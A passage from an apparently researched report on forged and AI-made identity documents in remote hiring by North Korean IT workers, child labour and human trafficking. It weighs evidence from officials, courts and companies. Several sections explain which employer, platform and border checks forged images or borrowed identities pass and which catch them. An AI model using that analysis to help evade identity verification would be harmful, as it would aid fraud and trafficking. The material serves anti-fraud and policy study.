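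The 19% fall also has several possible explanations. Some fraudsters may have moved to genuine documents, since they can persuade real customers to complete identity checks for them. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) reports research by Socure, another fraud-prevention company, suggesting that offenders are exploiting genuine identities to evade checks. A service would also record a fall if forgeries improved faster than its detectors. Entrust graded nearly 39% of the document fraud it caught as medium sophistication, but that figure excludes any fraud it missed.

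### What official figures add

In 2024, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and the FBI issued alerts about criminals who used generative AI to alter or invent identity documents. The frauds involved banks, cheques and loans, according to Das and colleagues. Such warnings are better evidence that the practice exists than a vendor's advertising is, but they don't measure how common it is.

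Frontex, the European Union's border agency, gathers reports of false documents that officers find on travellers. These reports are useful for counting physical counterfeits and borrowed passports, but they don't include forged images emailed to employers, which aren't carried across a border.

Das and colleagues cite losses of about $27 billion from US identity fraud in 2024 and more than 22,000 complaints of AI-related cybercrime in 2025, but neither figure measures how common forged document images are. Much identity fraud needs only a stolen password or card number, and an AI-related complaint may concern a cloned voice.

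Some forgeries never reach an identity check, so they don't appear in Entrust's data. Das and colleagues cite reports that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, used generative AI in 2025 to make South Korean military identity cards for deceptive emails. Those cards only had to convince the people who opened the emails. A false work permit that a recruiter sends to a worker's phone would also be missing from the data.

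### Why detected cases don't give the total

If a service knew its error rates exactly, it could estimate how many of its own applicants used forgeries. Let p be the share of applicants with forged documents, m the missed-forgery rate, a the false-alarm rate and f the share of applicants flagged. The flags consist of caught forgeries and false alarms:

f = p(1 − m) + a(1 − p)

Rearranging gives:

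p = (f − a) / (1 − m − a)

In the worked example, f is 2.93%, m is 5% and a is 2%. The formula gives 0.93% divided by 0.93, or 1%, which is correct.

The estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the service assumed a rate of 2.5% instead of 2%, it would estimate that only 0.46% of applicants had forged documents, less than half the true share. The service could easily be wrong by that much, because a detector's false-alarm rate can change with the kinds of document applicants submit and the countries they come from.

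Trained reviewers can remove false alarms from the count, but they can't add the forgeries that the software accepted. If a new image model made documents that the software always missed, a thousand of them would hardly change the number of flags. To correct for this, the service would need to know m for that model, but it can measure m only on forgeries it already knows about.

Even a perfect count of forgeries wouldn't show how many were made with AI. An investigator may be able to tell that a permit is false but not whether an image model, a template or hand editing produced it, especially from a photograph of a printout.

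Checking a random sample of accepted applications against issuing states' records or chip signatures would give a better estimate. The sample would have to be large, because in the worked example a service would have to recheck about 20,000 accepted applications to find ten forgeries. The service would also need issuing states to cooperate.

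## Forged identities in remote hiring, 2022 to 2026

An employer often looks at a worker's documents only after offering her the job. If the job is remote, the company's staff may never meet the person who does the work.

### What American employers check, and when

The platform is usually the first to check a freelancer's identity. It may require a picture of an identity document, and perhaps a selfie, before a new user can bid for contracts or withdraw money. The platform largely decides how strict to be. American and British right-to-work rules have mainly covered employees, and freelancers are normally independent contractors, so a client may never see a document.

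Recruiters read CVs, call referees and hold interviews. Some order a background check, which searches records under whatever name the applicant gave.

Employers must complete Form I-9, the federal form for verifying eligibility to work, for each employee they hire in the United States. The worker fills in her part by her first day, and the employer examines her documents within three business days after that. By then, a remote worker may already have a company laptop and passwords.

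The worker chooses which documents to show. A US passport or permanent resident card proves both identity and permission to work, or she can combine a driving licence with a Social Security card. The employer must accept documents that reasonably appear to be genuine and to relate to the person presenting them. An ordinary manager is supposed to be able to apply that standard without special equipment.

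Normally the employer, or almost anyone it appoints, has to inspect the original documents with the worker present. Since August 2023, employers enrolled in E-Verify, a federal database check, have been able to inspect documents remotely instead. They look at copies of the documents, then have the worker hold up the same documents in a live video call.

E-Verify compares the name, birth date and numbers on the form with records at the Social Security Administration and the Department of Homeland Security. For US passports, permanent resident cards and federal work-permit cards, it also shows the employer a stored photo to compare with the one on the document. It doesn't do this for driving licences. Many private employers can choose whether to use E-Verify, although some states and federal contracts require it.

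### What British employers check

British employers must check that a worker has permission to work before she starts. Most foreign workers now prove their status online. The worker generates a share code on a government website and gives it to the employer, who enters it with the worker's date of birth to see her permission to work and her portrait from Home Office records. The employer must then compare the portrait with the worker, in person or over video.

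British and Irish citizens with a valid passport can instead use an identity provider certified under a government framework. The employer can also inspect original documents, with the worker in the room or on a live video link.

An employer who carries out a right-to-work check properly has a defence against a civil penalty of up to £45,000 for each illegal worker, or £60,000 for repeat breaches. The defence holds even if the papers were forged, provided the forgery wasn't reasonably apparent.

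| Check | When | Does the employer or checker see a portrait from the state's own records? |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance platform | When the user opens or verifies an account | Rarely |
| Form I-9 | Within three business days of starting work | No |
| E-Verify | The same | Yes for US passports and federal cards, no for driving licences |
| UK share code | Before work starts | Yes |
| UK certified provider | Before work starts | Only if it reads the passport's chip |
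| UK inspection of originals | Before work starts | No |

Suppose Eriksson, the applicant with the Utopian passport, wants to clean offices in Leeds. The company needs a share code, which an invented Eriksson can't generate because she has no Home Office record, so the picture of her passport is almost irrelevant. A forger would do better to present her as British or, in the United States, as a citizen with a driving licence, since that avoids a comparison with a stored portrait.

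### A match proves that a record exists

If a worker gives the name, birth date and Social Security number of a real American, E-Verify can correctly report that this American is authorized to work, but it can't identify who entered the details.

The US government has long known about this weakness. In an evaluation for the Department of Homeland Security using 2008 data, the research firm Westat estimated that E-Verify wrongly confirmed about 54% of the unauthorised workers whose details employers submitted, mainly because of identity fraud. The estimate is old, and the government has since added passport portraits to the system, but a worker can still avoid the portrait check by presenting other documents.

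Adding a selfie check doesn't help if the licence combines a real person's details with the worker's own face. The details match the record and the selfie matches the photo on the licence, but neither check confirms that the worker is the person in the record.

### North Korean IT workers

The best-documented cases of forged identities in hiring involve North Korean IT workers, the subject of the UN experts' letter to OnlyFake. North Korea directs skilled workers, many of them in China and Russia, to take remote jobs under false identities and send most of their pay home.

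In December 2024, US prosecutors in St. Louis charged 14 North Koreans who worked for two state-controlled companies. According to the Justice Department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted*, the group used false, stolen and borrowed identities to get jobs at American companies and non-profits, and generated at least $88 million over about six years. The two companies employed at least 130 IT workers. If all 130 worked for the full six years, they averaged about $9,400 a month each, close to the $10,000 that superiors ordered some of them to earn. These are allegations, and both totals are minimums.

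Some of the alleged deception was careless. The group built websites for fake former employers. The text included a disjointed sentence about nobody loving pain for its own sake, apparently translated from the Latin filler that web designers use. A recruiter who read the page would have noticed something was wrong.

Later schemes also used many real people's names. In April 2026, a court sentenced two men who had hosted laptops for a scheme that used the identities of at least 80 Americans at more than 100 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, ran a website that sold and rented identities to overseas workers for use on freelance platforms, and managed up to 871 identities. Help Net Security's *Man gets five years for aiding North Korean IT employment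 scam* (2026) reports that he agreed to forfeit more than $1.4 million.

Didenko forfeited only a little more than OnlyFake's creator did, but he was sentenced to five years, while the creator spent one year in custody. Didenko had stolen real people's identities and sold them, run at least three "laptop farms", where helpers keep company laptops switched on so that workers abroad can control them, and helped move the wages overseas.

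The prosecuted cases cover only a small part of the trade. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) cites a US Treasury statement that such schemes generated nearly $800 million in 2024. These sums don't measure how often employers relied on forged documents, because a scheme can also use a genuine document lent by its owner.

### How much of the forgery used AI

The clearest evidence comes from records that GitLab, a code-hosting company, found in accounts belonging to North Korean operators. One team had created 135 fake identities by September 2024, many of them Serbian. It made new portraits with face-swapping software. For passports, it used only unpaid samples from VerifTools, a forgery service that US authorities later shut down. The team then submitted the passports to professional networking sites to get its accounts verified.

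The team's own database recorded success in just over 40% of verification attempts. That is far above the one forgery in ten that NIST's rules allow through, but those rules don't bind networking sites, and GitLab doesn't say how many attempts there were. The figure doesn't directly measure how often forgeries fool employers, but a verified profile still helps an applicant because a recruiter may assume somebody has already checked their identity.

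The documented use of AI in those passports was for the face. Another operator in GitLab's files used no image model for his documents, as far as the records show. He controlled 21 identities based on real people. Eight were American, and for five of those he used Photoshop to put his own portrait into stolen documents, leaving the valid details unchanged.

Security companies make broader claims. Nisos' *DPRK IT Worker Tradecraft Between 2022 and 2025* lists AI image manipulation among the workers' methods, and Critical Start's *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers* (2026) says the workers often alter identity documents with AI tools. Critical Start points to the metadata of one submitted driving licence, but a single licence is not enough to show that this happens often. Metadata can identify the software that handled a file, but it may not show what that software changed.

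### Photographs taken eight minutes apart

The security company Huntress examined documents from several suspected North Korean hires in 2026. In February, an Australian client asked it about three healthcare employees who claimed to be Chinese. Huntress's *Insights into Suspected DPRK Workers* (2026) describes passports, identity cards and electricity bills from two of them. Each set looked legitimate at first glance.

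The two workers' documents looked much more suspicious when compared. The passports were issued one day apart, the identity cards had the same validity period, and both workers supposedly lived on the same street. Someone had photographed the two passports eight minutes apart, and both workers seem to have submitted a picture of the back of the same card, with the same damage. The electricity bills contained misspelled words and links to a power company in Arizona.

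According to the metadata, the pictures were taken with an iPhone. Unless someone also faked the metadata, the forgers photographed physical counterfeits, and software that detects only generated images might have missed them. The employer had both files, and comparing them would have exposed the counterfeits.

### The August 2026 case

In August, Huntress searched its clients for remote-control devices that North Korean workers had used elsewhere. It found a sales and marketing employee who had started 13 days earlier. Files on the employee's computer included identity documents with a real person's details and identification numbers that passed validation. Someone had altered the photograph to look like the new employee and digitally overlaid a signature on each document.

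The name, birth date and licence location matched those of a person whose police booking photograph, available online, showed a different face. Browsing records suggest that the worker may have used the documents for Form I-9, though Huntress doesn't establish this or say whether the employer used E-Verify. It also doesn't say that AI made the alterations.

*How Forged Photo IDs Bypass Hiring Verification* (Bhatia, 2026) argues that the documents passed validation because the data was genuine. That is right, but "validation" can mean anything from testing a number's format to asking the issuing authority. Huntress doesn't say which it used, though either would have approved a real person's number.

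| Check | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identification numbers | Pass | They belonged to a real person |
| Name and birth date against records | Pass | So did they |
| Selfie against the document | Pass | The document showed the worker's face |
| Original card, inspected in person | Fail, unless the worker had a good counterfeit | An image file has no card to inspect |
| Card held up on live video | Uncertain | The worker might have a counterfeit or manipulate the video |
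| Face against the issuer's stored portrait | Fail | The stored portrait showed somebody else |

A check against the stored portrait would have been the most reliable way to catch the forgery. American states hold portraits for driving licences, but employers generally can't see them, and this worker's forged identity depended on that.

A web search for the name might also have worked, since that is how the booking photograph became useful. But it is a poor routine check, because most people whose identities are stolen have no such photograph online, and an employer who runs these searches will also find honest applicants' arrests.

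Okta, an identity-management company, describes a similar case. A worker it calls EM claimed to be a US citizen and presented an identity document almost identical to one that a real man had held up in a picture on Facebook. The forger had changed the portrait and signature and copied everything else from the picture.

### Hiring someone to be the face

The FBI has changed its advice as North Korean IT workers have adapted. The FBI (2025) recommended comparing photographs across an applicant's profiles and, where possible, requiring drug tests or fingerprinting in person. By October 2026, the workers were paying Americans to take these tests and give fingerprints for them. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) lists interviews, fingerprints, urine samples and the verification of false identities among the services they buy.

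An Ohio indictment unsealed that month describes the same tactic. Conspirators abroad allegedly had an American helper hire an actor for an in-person job interview, according to VOA's *DOJ charges 14 in North Korean IT worker scheme*. One fake employee sent a form supposedly signed by a psychologist to avoid using a camera. National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud* (2026) reports that the alleged scheme reached more than 70 companies and used stolen and fabricated documents.

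Meeting the applicant is therefore not enough to verify identity. The employer has to establish that the person interviewed matches the state's records and is the one who does the work. That means repeating the face comparison after hiring, perhaps at unannounced video meetings, and sending the laptop only to an address the employer has checked. A helper who lends his own genuine identity and attends every meeting would still pass, but paying him costs more than using a forged picture.

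*The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) shows how workers divide up these roles. McKenzie, a researcher, talked his way into a cell's online workspace and followed a recruit he calls Jasmine. She had no technical skills. The cell chose her for her spoken English, gave her a persona and had her meeting a client's chief executive within days, while others did the programming. A US staffing agency, which McKenzie believes was a front, placed the workers. Clients who leave identity checks to an agency rely on it to be honest as well as competent.

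GitLab found that a worker in Moscow, who was recruiting helpers in America and Britain, wanted people to host laptops and was content if they wouldn't lend their names or attend meetings. GitLab infers that technical controls, such as checks on a computer's location, may obstruct these workers more than identity checks do. The inference is tentative because it rests on one man's recruiting.

### Whether the workers are themselves in forced labour

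The people who use these papers may also be victims. A 2024 report on North Korean forced labour by the UN human rights office, based on 183 interviews, described overseas work as one of six forms of it. Former workers told of constant surveillance, confiscated passports and a state that took most of their wages. Since 2017, American law has presumed that goods made by North Korean workers anywhere are products of forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise.

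That evidence mostly concerns work such as construction and logging. GitLab's records provide rarer evidence about an IT cell of eight men who probably lived and worked together in Beijing. Their manager kept copies of their passports, could connect to their computers and measured each man's earnings against a target every quarter. He also wrote reviews that covered laundry, haircuts and loyalty to party values. One member exchanged messages with a contact by repeatedly overwriting a hidden comment in a large, irrelevant piece of code, possibly to hide the exchange from his superiors.

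The cell's members each earned an average of about $14,000 per quarter. According to VOA, the FBI estimates that the government receives 85% to 90% of what IT workers earn. If that share applied to this cell, each man kept roughly $1,400 to $2,100 a quarter, or $470 to $700 a month.

Andrei Lankov, a historian of North Korea, has argued that the country's overseas workers are not slaves, because people compete and pay bribes for the postings. Even a small share of a foreign wage can be far more than they would earn at home. The St. Louis indictment describes prizes for top earners, which suggests that managers relied partly on rewards.

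A worker who competed for a posting in Beijing may still be in forced labour if he can't quit. GitLab's records are good evidence of control, but they don't show what happened to anyone who tried to leave, and a copy of a passport doesn't show that the passport was confiscated. Forced labour is likely among IT workers as a group, but it is less well documented than among the manual workers.

The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) notes that a 2017 UN Security Council resolution requires states to send home North Koreans who earn income abroad, with limited exceptions. Those exceptions leave room for refugee and human rights law. A state that sends a worker home without a proper interview could be returning a forced labourer to the government that exploited him.

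Some of the workers also extort money from their employers, and the FBI reports death threats against former managers and their families. The non-punishment principle fits a worker who used a false passport on a superior's orders, but it is much harder to apply to one who made a death threat, even to meet a quota.

### Children on adults' papers

A North Korean remote worker knows that his papers are false, but his employer usually doesn't. In low-paid physical work, a recruiter or relative may supply the papers, and the worker may not understand what they say, while the employer may have good reason to suspect they are false.

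In February 2023, the US Department of Labor announced that Packers Sanitation Services, a company that cleaned slaughterhouses overnight, had employed at least 102 children aged 13 to 17 at 13 plants in eight states. Children had used false identities to pass as adults. They worked with dangerous chemicals and cleaned saws used to cut up carcasses. The company paid a penalty of $15,138 for each child, the maximum at the time, for a total of about $1.5 million.

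Packers said that it prohibited the employment of anyone under 18 and ran new hires through E-Verify, and it raised the possibility of identity theft. This could be true, since E-Verify would approve a real adult's details whoever submitted them. It could still be a poor excuse, because the I-9 standard also requires the document to relate reasonably to the person presenting it, and a manager would have reason to doubt an adult's papers on seeing a 13-year-old present them.

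The department said that the company's own systems had flagged some of the workers as minors and that the company ignored the flags. This is the strongest evidence on whether the company was deceived, because a forgery can explain how a child got through the first check but not why nobody acted on a later warning.

### Deceived, or not looking

US immigration law treats an employer as knowing that a worker is unauthorised if a reasonably careful person would have realised it from the circumstances. In Britain, an employer can be criminally liable if they had reasonable cause to believe it. Employers in either country cannot rely on paperwork that looks in order if it was obvious that the worker was unauthorised.

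In practice, tidy paperwork still helps employers. A brief check lets an employer keep a worker it needs, whom a closer check might rule out, and still have a signed form on file. Contractors make it easier to avoid blame, because the slaughterhouse can say that it left hiring to the cleaning company, and the cleaning company can blame the worker's papers.

There is usually less reason to suspect employers of wilful blindness in North Korean cases. An employer risks data theft, extortion and a breach of sanctions, and gains little beyond somewhat cheaper labour. *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reports that even a US federal agency hired one of these workers. But the joint alert also lists applicants who offer to work below the market rate, and a client who gets a skilled programmer cheaply has some incentive not to ask why.

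Investigators can learn more from what an employer did after a warning than from how good the forgery was. Emails about a worker's age, several workers sharing one bank account, or a new file with the same face under a different name would be hard to explain as honest mistakes.

Detecting the forgery doesn't necessarily help the worker. If E-Verify reports a mismatch, she has to contest it with a federal agency, which isn't safe if she is using a name her recruiter gave her. She is likely to leave that job and start another under a different name. A manager who asked her privately who had supplied the papers, and knew which trafficking helpline to call, could help her more than the E-Verify check does.

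### The risk of discrimination

Stricter checks may also hurt people whose papers are genuine. When the US Congress made employers check workers' documents in 1986, it also ordered a study of the law's effects. The General Accounting Office surveyed employers and estimated in 1990 that the law had led 461,000 employers, or 10%, to begin discriminating by national origin. Some rejected applicants who looked or sounded foreign, and others demanded documents only from such applicants.

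The office also sent matched pairs of Hispanic and Anglo testers to apply for the same jobs in Chicago and San Diego. The Anglo testers received 52% more offers. The experiment can't show how much of the gap the new law caused, since employers discriminated before it too. The survey is better evidence of the law's effect, and it probably understates the problem because employers were reporting on themselves.

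The law now bars employers from concluding that a worker is unauthorised because of her accent or appearance, and from demanding extra or particular documents because of her citizenship or national origin. An employer who reads about North Korean infiltration and starts asking only Asian applicants for passports is likely to break the law. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) therefore treats screening and investigating suspected North Korean workers as a problem for employment lawyers as well as security staff.

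One reply is that managers have less room to decide who looks suspicious if the same system compares every new worker with a stored portrait. Britain's share code works partly like this, although citizens and foreigners still go through different checks.

Applying the same check to every worker can still produce more errors for some groups than for others. Westat estimated that E-Verify initially failed to confirm about 2.6% of authorised workers born abroad, compared with 0.1% of those born in the United States. Name changes and late updates to citizenship records were among the causes. For the system to be fair, workers need a quick way to correct their records, and employers must not dismiss them in the meantime.

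On balance, the stored portrait is worth having, because it addresses the weakness that forged papers exploit and applies equally to any face. The softer warning signs are much harder to justify as grounds for rejection. The joint alert lists awkward language in a profile, but plenty of honest migrants write awkward English. Huntress recommends extra attention to recently issued documents, which a worker will have if she escaped an employer who kept her passport and her consulate has just replaced it.

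## What is known of traffickers' use of AI-made papers, 2024 to 2026

Before they had any cases to report, officials warned that traffickers would use generative AI. Most of what they have published since is about job advertisements and online profiles, and the official evidence on AI-made passports, visas and work permits is only a few sentences long.

### The warning of November 2024

On 1 November 2024, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) and the Regional Support Office (RSO) of the Bali Process launched a joint brief in Vienna that gave an early warning about traffickers' use of AI. The Bali Process is an intergovernmental forum on people smuggling and trafficking whose members are mainly in Asia and the Pacific. Bali Process RSO's *New RSO and OSCE report aims to initiate inter-regional conversation* (2024) describes traffickers' use of AI at that time as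 limited, although criminal groups were already testing it.

*New Frontiers* (2024), a brief by the OSCE and the Bali Process RSO, reports that there had been "very little research" into how traffickers use generative AI. It discusses false papers only in a two-page passage on deepfakes. A summary in that passage states that criminals can generate identity documents and certificates to deceive victims and launder money. The text below the summary adds passports and visas but gives money laundering as the only purpose, citing a blog post by the security company Kaspersky about how fraudsters get past identity checks. The brief describes no case of a trafficker using an AI-made document.

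The two bodies consider three uses of deepfakes most likely in trafficking: inventing a person, impersonating a real one such as a relative, and making sexual images to coerce a victim. Making false papers is not among them either.

Traffickers were expected to use AI mostly to deceive and pressure people in online conversations. Criminals were already pasting machine translations into their messages, and scam centres had less need for recruits who spoke a particular language. A recruiter may gain more from being able to write fluently in a worker's own language than from a picture of a visa.

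### What Europol and INTERPOL named

In March 2025, Europol, the European Union's police agency, listed migrant smuggling among the crimes that generative AI makes more sophisticated, according to Biometric Update. The article also mentions well-falsified documents, but its example is invoices used in business fraud.

Three months later, INTERPOL published a *Crime Trend Update* (2025) on scam centres. It says that criminals have reportedly used AI to make convincing job advertisements that attract trafficking victims. It also describes AI-made photographs and profiles, which scammers use for sextortion and romance fraud. The press release (INTERPOL, 2025) omits "reportedly", which makes the claim about advertisements sound firmer.

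The update doesn't mention passports, visas, work permits or any other identity papers. This is only weak evidence that recruiters weren't forging them with AI, because the passage on AI is a short paragraph in a section on future directions. But INTERPOL had been studying this form of trafficking since 2022, and its analysts evidently didn't consider AI-made papers a main feature of the trafficking.

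### What border officials reported

The Bali Process RSO holds an annual forum where border officers compare what they see at work. In January 2025, more than 120 delegates met in Bangkok and mapped smuggling and trafficking routes. They identified greater Bangkok, Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta as key centres for producing forged documents, according to the RSO's *Outcome Report Third RSO Border Forum*.

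The report doesn't connect those centres with AI or give the number or type of documents they produce. It calls document fraud a major tool for traffickers and smugglers, but its examples come mostly from smuggling, such as forged papers and swapped boarding passes on routes to Europe. The delegates said trafficking victims often entered legally on tourist or student visas.

A raid five months later supports what they said about Kuala Lumpur. The Vibes' *Immigration Dept dismantles forged visa and Temporary Work Visit Pass syndicate* (2025) reports that Malaysian officers broke up a group in and around the city that printed counterfeit visa stickers and work passes and sold them to undocumented migrants already in the country.

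The next forum, attended by 140 delegates from 35 states and organisations in November 2025, produced the most direct official statement so far. Bali Process RSO's *Outcome Report Fourth RSO Border Forum* lists tactics that had changed since January, and records that AI-generated "visa artefacts", substituted photographs and misuse of pilgrimage travel "are in use".

This is a claim about what criminals are doing, whereas the 2024 brief described what they could do. But it is a single line that gives no number of cases, example or country. The report doesn't define "visa artefacts", which could mean whole visas, stamps, or letters announcing that a visa has been approved. It also doesn't specify whether the people carrying them were smuggled or trafficked.

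Elsewhere in the report, Pakistan's delegates describe traffickers who used pilgrimages to Iraq, Iran and Saudi Arabia as cover and diverted the travellers into begging. The forum's key outcomes again include substituted photographs, along with altered visas and people travelling on someone else's genuine passport. They don't mention AI-generated visas, and neither does the account of the workshop on fraudulent travel documents. If many officers had been finding AI-generated visas, the organisers would probably have mentioned them.

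The same report does connect forged visas with trafficking in one place. New Zealand's delegates reported trafficking cases in which Vietnamese nationals used fake visas, and some of those people ended up growing cannabis. The report gives no number for these cases either and doesn't explain who made the visas or how.

The Bali Process RSO reports that officials discussed AI-generated documents again at a later workshop, apparently in mid-2026, along with photomorphing. In photomorphing, a forger blends or manipulates the portrait on a genuine document. The second mention makes it more likely that somebody had seen AI-generated documents at a border, but it isn't independent confirmation, because the same office organised both meetings and some of the same people may have attended.

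### The Poipet accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes the nearest thing to a documented case, a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely operated from Cambodia, in or near the border town of Poipet. The users generated images of forged passports, and some of them also seem to have managed workers who were not free to leave.

OpenAI lists the passports among the materials the network used in its scams, along with legal notices and stock purchase confirmations. The scammers posed as investment experts, romantic partners and police officers, and a passport could make any of these identities more believable to the people they were scamming. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the network showed a forged passport to a worker or put a worker's name on one.

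Separate evidence about workers shows that some users made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals, accommodation, visas and work permits. The Record's *OpenAI* adds that the advertisements were aimed at people in India. Other users kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines. Some conversations referred to escape attempts and detention.

The users also translated discussions of work permits and visa overstays. An overstay normally begins with a lawful entry, so at least some of the workers had probably crossed the border with genuine permission. If so, the network did not need to forge visas for them, even though it had software that could generate images of visas.

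OpenAI says it can't determine any individual's circumstances. Its evidence is what people typed into their accounts, and outsiders can't examine those conversations.

In a Colombian case from the same month, suspects allegedly used software to change their faces and voices on video calls, so that customers in seven countries believed they were speaking to American consular staff, according to Pulzo's *Red criminal usaba inteligencia artificial para suplantar funcionarios*. They charged $500 to $2,000 for help with a visa. Police seized US residence cards and naturalisation certificates in the raids, but the reported use of AI was to impersonate officials. OECD's entry on the case in a public database of AI incidents, *Transnational AI-Driven Visa Fraud Network Dismantled in Colombia* (2026), has a title that could wrongly suggest AI-made visas. The alleged crime was fraud, and the victims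 lost money but were not moved or put to work.

### Why no confirmed case has appeared

As of late 2026, no public court case or survivor's account appears to identify an AI-made passport, visa or work permit as a tool for recruiting, moving or holding a trafficked worker. This absence is striking after two years of warnings, but it doesn't prove that traffickers haven't used such papers.

Survivors are badly placed to notice that their papers were made with AI. Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent four months in a compound on the Myanmar border, told reporters how criminals there used AI to commit fraud, according to Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025). He saw this happen, but a worker who receives a picture of a permit sees only the finished image, and if her captors take her phone, she probably loses the picture too.

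Prosecutors also have little reason to find out how a forger made a visa. They need to prove that it was false and that the defendant knew this. An expert's opinion that an image model drew it would add cost without increasing the defendant's sentence. The visa may therefore appear in court records only as "forged", however it was made.

Trafficking cases can also take years to prosecute, and general image models have been able to draw a recognisable passport only since the spring of 2025. In the Georgia farm case, two and a half years passed between Sofi's rescue and the sentencing hearing at which she testified. A trafficker who sent a worker an AI-made permit in the summer of 2025 might not face trial until 2028.

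These reasons explain how a few cases could go unnoticed. They would be less convincing if AI-made papers were common, because police regularly seize traffickers' phones and computers, which would still hold the prompts and unfinished pictures. OpenAI found the forged passports from Poipet in that kind of record.

### Where a picture is enough

Whether a forged picture helps a trafficker depends on who looks at it. The table below lists the stages of a typical case, and the last column gives a method that needs no forged identity document, visa or permit.

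| Stage | Who looks | Would a picture be enough? | Method without such a forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job offer | The worker | Often | An advertisement and a promise |
| Visa application | A consulate | For supporting papers, if nobody verifies them | A real sponsor who lies |
| Check-in | Airline staff | Sometimes, as a printed electronic visa | A tourist visa or visa-free travel |
| Border | An officer with access to state records | Rarely | The same, or a corrupt officer |
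| Hiring | An employer or agency | Often, if it accepts emailed scans | An employer who doesn't check |
| Bank account | An identity-checking service | Sometimes | The worker's own passport and face |

**The job offer** is the easiest stage at which to use a forgery, because the worker usually has nothing to compare the picture with. Recruiters already use forged visas this way. DT Next's *Chennai airport police nab man for fake Azerbaijan visas* describes Gurumurthy, 30, who answered a WhatsApp message about working abroad and paid an agent 150,000 rupees. At least four people received forged Azerbaijani work visas and false letters of appointment. In April 2026, Delhi police broke up a similar scheme that had allegedly deceived hundreds of job-seekers, according to ThePrint's *Delhi Police bust interstate fake visa, overseas job racket; three held* (2026). Immigration New Zealand also warns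 applicants that scammers sometimes supply fake visas.

None of these accounts attributes the visas to AI. They also describe fraudsters who took fees, and whose needs differ from a trafficker's. The agent in Chennai had made his money once Gurumurthy paid, so it didn't matter to him whether the visa would work at an airport in Azerbaijan. A trafficker profits mainly from labour, so he needs the worker to arrive, and he loses the price of the ticket if a border officer turns her away.

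A trafficker could solve this by using a forged work permit only to persuade the worker. He could send her a picture of it, then tell her to enter as a tourist because the permit will be waiting for her. But he may not need a forgery if a promise is enough to persuade her. The Mainstream's *Job scam ring busted after victims trafficked abroad for cyber fraud* (2026) describes an Indian man whose recruiters offered him a job in Thailand in July 2025. They told him to get a visa on arrival and convert it into a work visa later. He received a ticket to Bangkok the next month and ended up in a Myanmar scam operation.

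A picture of a permit could reassure a recruit who follows IOM's advice and questions travel on a tourist visa, which UN News lists as a warning sign. Her best protection is to ask the authority that supposedly issued the permit. In January 2026, Kenya's labour ministry checked recruitment papers for jobs in Oman and found that the ministry stamps on them were fake, according to People Daily's *Revealed* (2026). But a job-seeker may not know which office to ask, or may be afraid of losing the job while she waits for a reply.

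Forged images can also be used in **visa applications**. Consulates ask applicants for evidence of a job, money or qualifications, and often accept scans of contracts, bank letters and certificates, which image models can imitate more easily than passports. If a consulate believes the forgeries, it issues a genuine visa. Delegates at the fourth forum described travellers who combined genuine visas with forged supporting papers on air routes to Europe and North America, a pattern the report presents as long-standing.

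A consulate can stop this by verifying the papers. The New Zealand embassy in Bangkok told Thai police that people had submitted fake documents with their visa applications. The police arrested a couple who had advertised jobs abroad and charged each applicant 70,000 baht (roughly $2,000). Bangkok Post's *Couple arrested for duping job seekers* reports that the couple had been involved in five earlier cases of falsifying documents. The embassy protected the applicants from whatever they would have faced abroad, but they had lost their fees and the false applications were in their names.

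A trafficker who places a worker under a false name may also need to satisfy an **employer or agency** that has never met her and accepts a scan by email. The North Korean cases show that forged images can get people through remote hiring. Farm workers and cleaners have to turn up in person, so the employer can ask for the original document. The Malaysian group's customers presumably bought printed passes because a picture on a phone wouldn't satisfy a police officer or a cautious employer.

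The fourth forum's delegates also reported more combinations of genuine and forged documents, including documents for children. The report gives no explanation for these combinations, but one use would be to pass a child off as an adult to an agency that never sees her.

The 2024 brief emphasised the use of AI-made papers to open **bank accounts**, since traffickers need to move their profits. But a trafficker who holds a captive worker's passport doesn't need to forge anything to open an account in her name. He can make her sit in front of the camera for the liveness check, and every step of a remote identity check would then pass because the document is genuine and her face matches it.

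Forgery becomes useful to a trafficker when he wants more bank accounts than he has workers. A forged ID image that combines a worker's face with an invented name could pass both the face match and the liveness check, and he could repeat this with other names. A bank can detect this by comparing its customers' portraits, but not if he opens each account at a different bank. Investigators who later trace the money will find the worker's face on the accounts, which gives her another reason to fear the police.

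### At the airport and the border

A picture of a passport is almost useless to somebody who has to hand over a booklet with a chip. Visas usually have no chip, but the issuing country keeps a record of each one. Most European countries, for example, share a database of visa applicants' fingerprints and photographs, so an officer who looks up a forged sticker finds no matching record.

Electronic visas are easier to imitate because they have no special paper or ink to examine. Many countries send the visa as a file, which the traveller prints or shows on a phone, so a forged image can look exactly like the real thing. An officer in the issuing country can still look up the visa's number, but airline staff, who decide earlier in the journey whether to let the passenger board, may have only the printout to go on. Some governments check passengers' details before departure and can tell the airline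 to refuse them boarding, but delegates at the fourth forum complained of uneven access to such systems.

Small land crossings may have the same problem. At the third forum, several countries asked for more staff and training at remote posts, and delegates described large differences in technology across the region. An officer without a working connection has to judge the paper by eye. An AI-made visa is most likely to get someone across at those crossings, though a forgery made with an ordinary template and a good printer could also work there.

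Stronger checks on documents don't necessarily expose trafficking. Most of the victims whom the delegates described would pass a chip reader, because they carry their own passports and have permission to enter. Automatic gates also leave officers less time with each traveller, and so fewer chances to notice, for example, that a young man can't name his employer. Viet Nam's delegates also said that some airlines barely compare passengers' faces with their passports. This helps people travel on borrowed passports, which doesn't require an image model.

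### Whether cheap forgery widens trafficking

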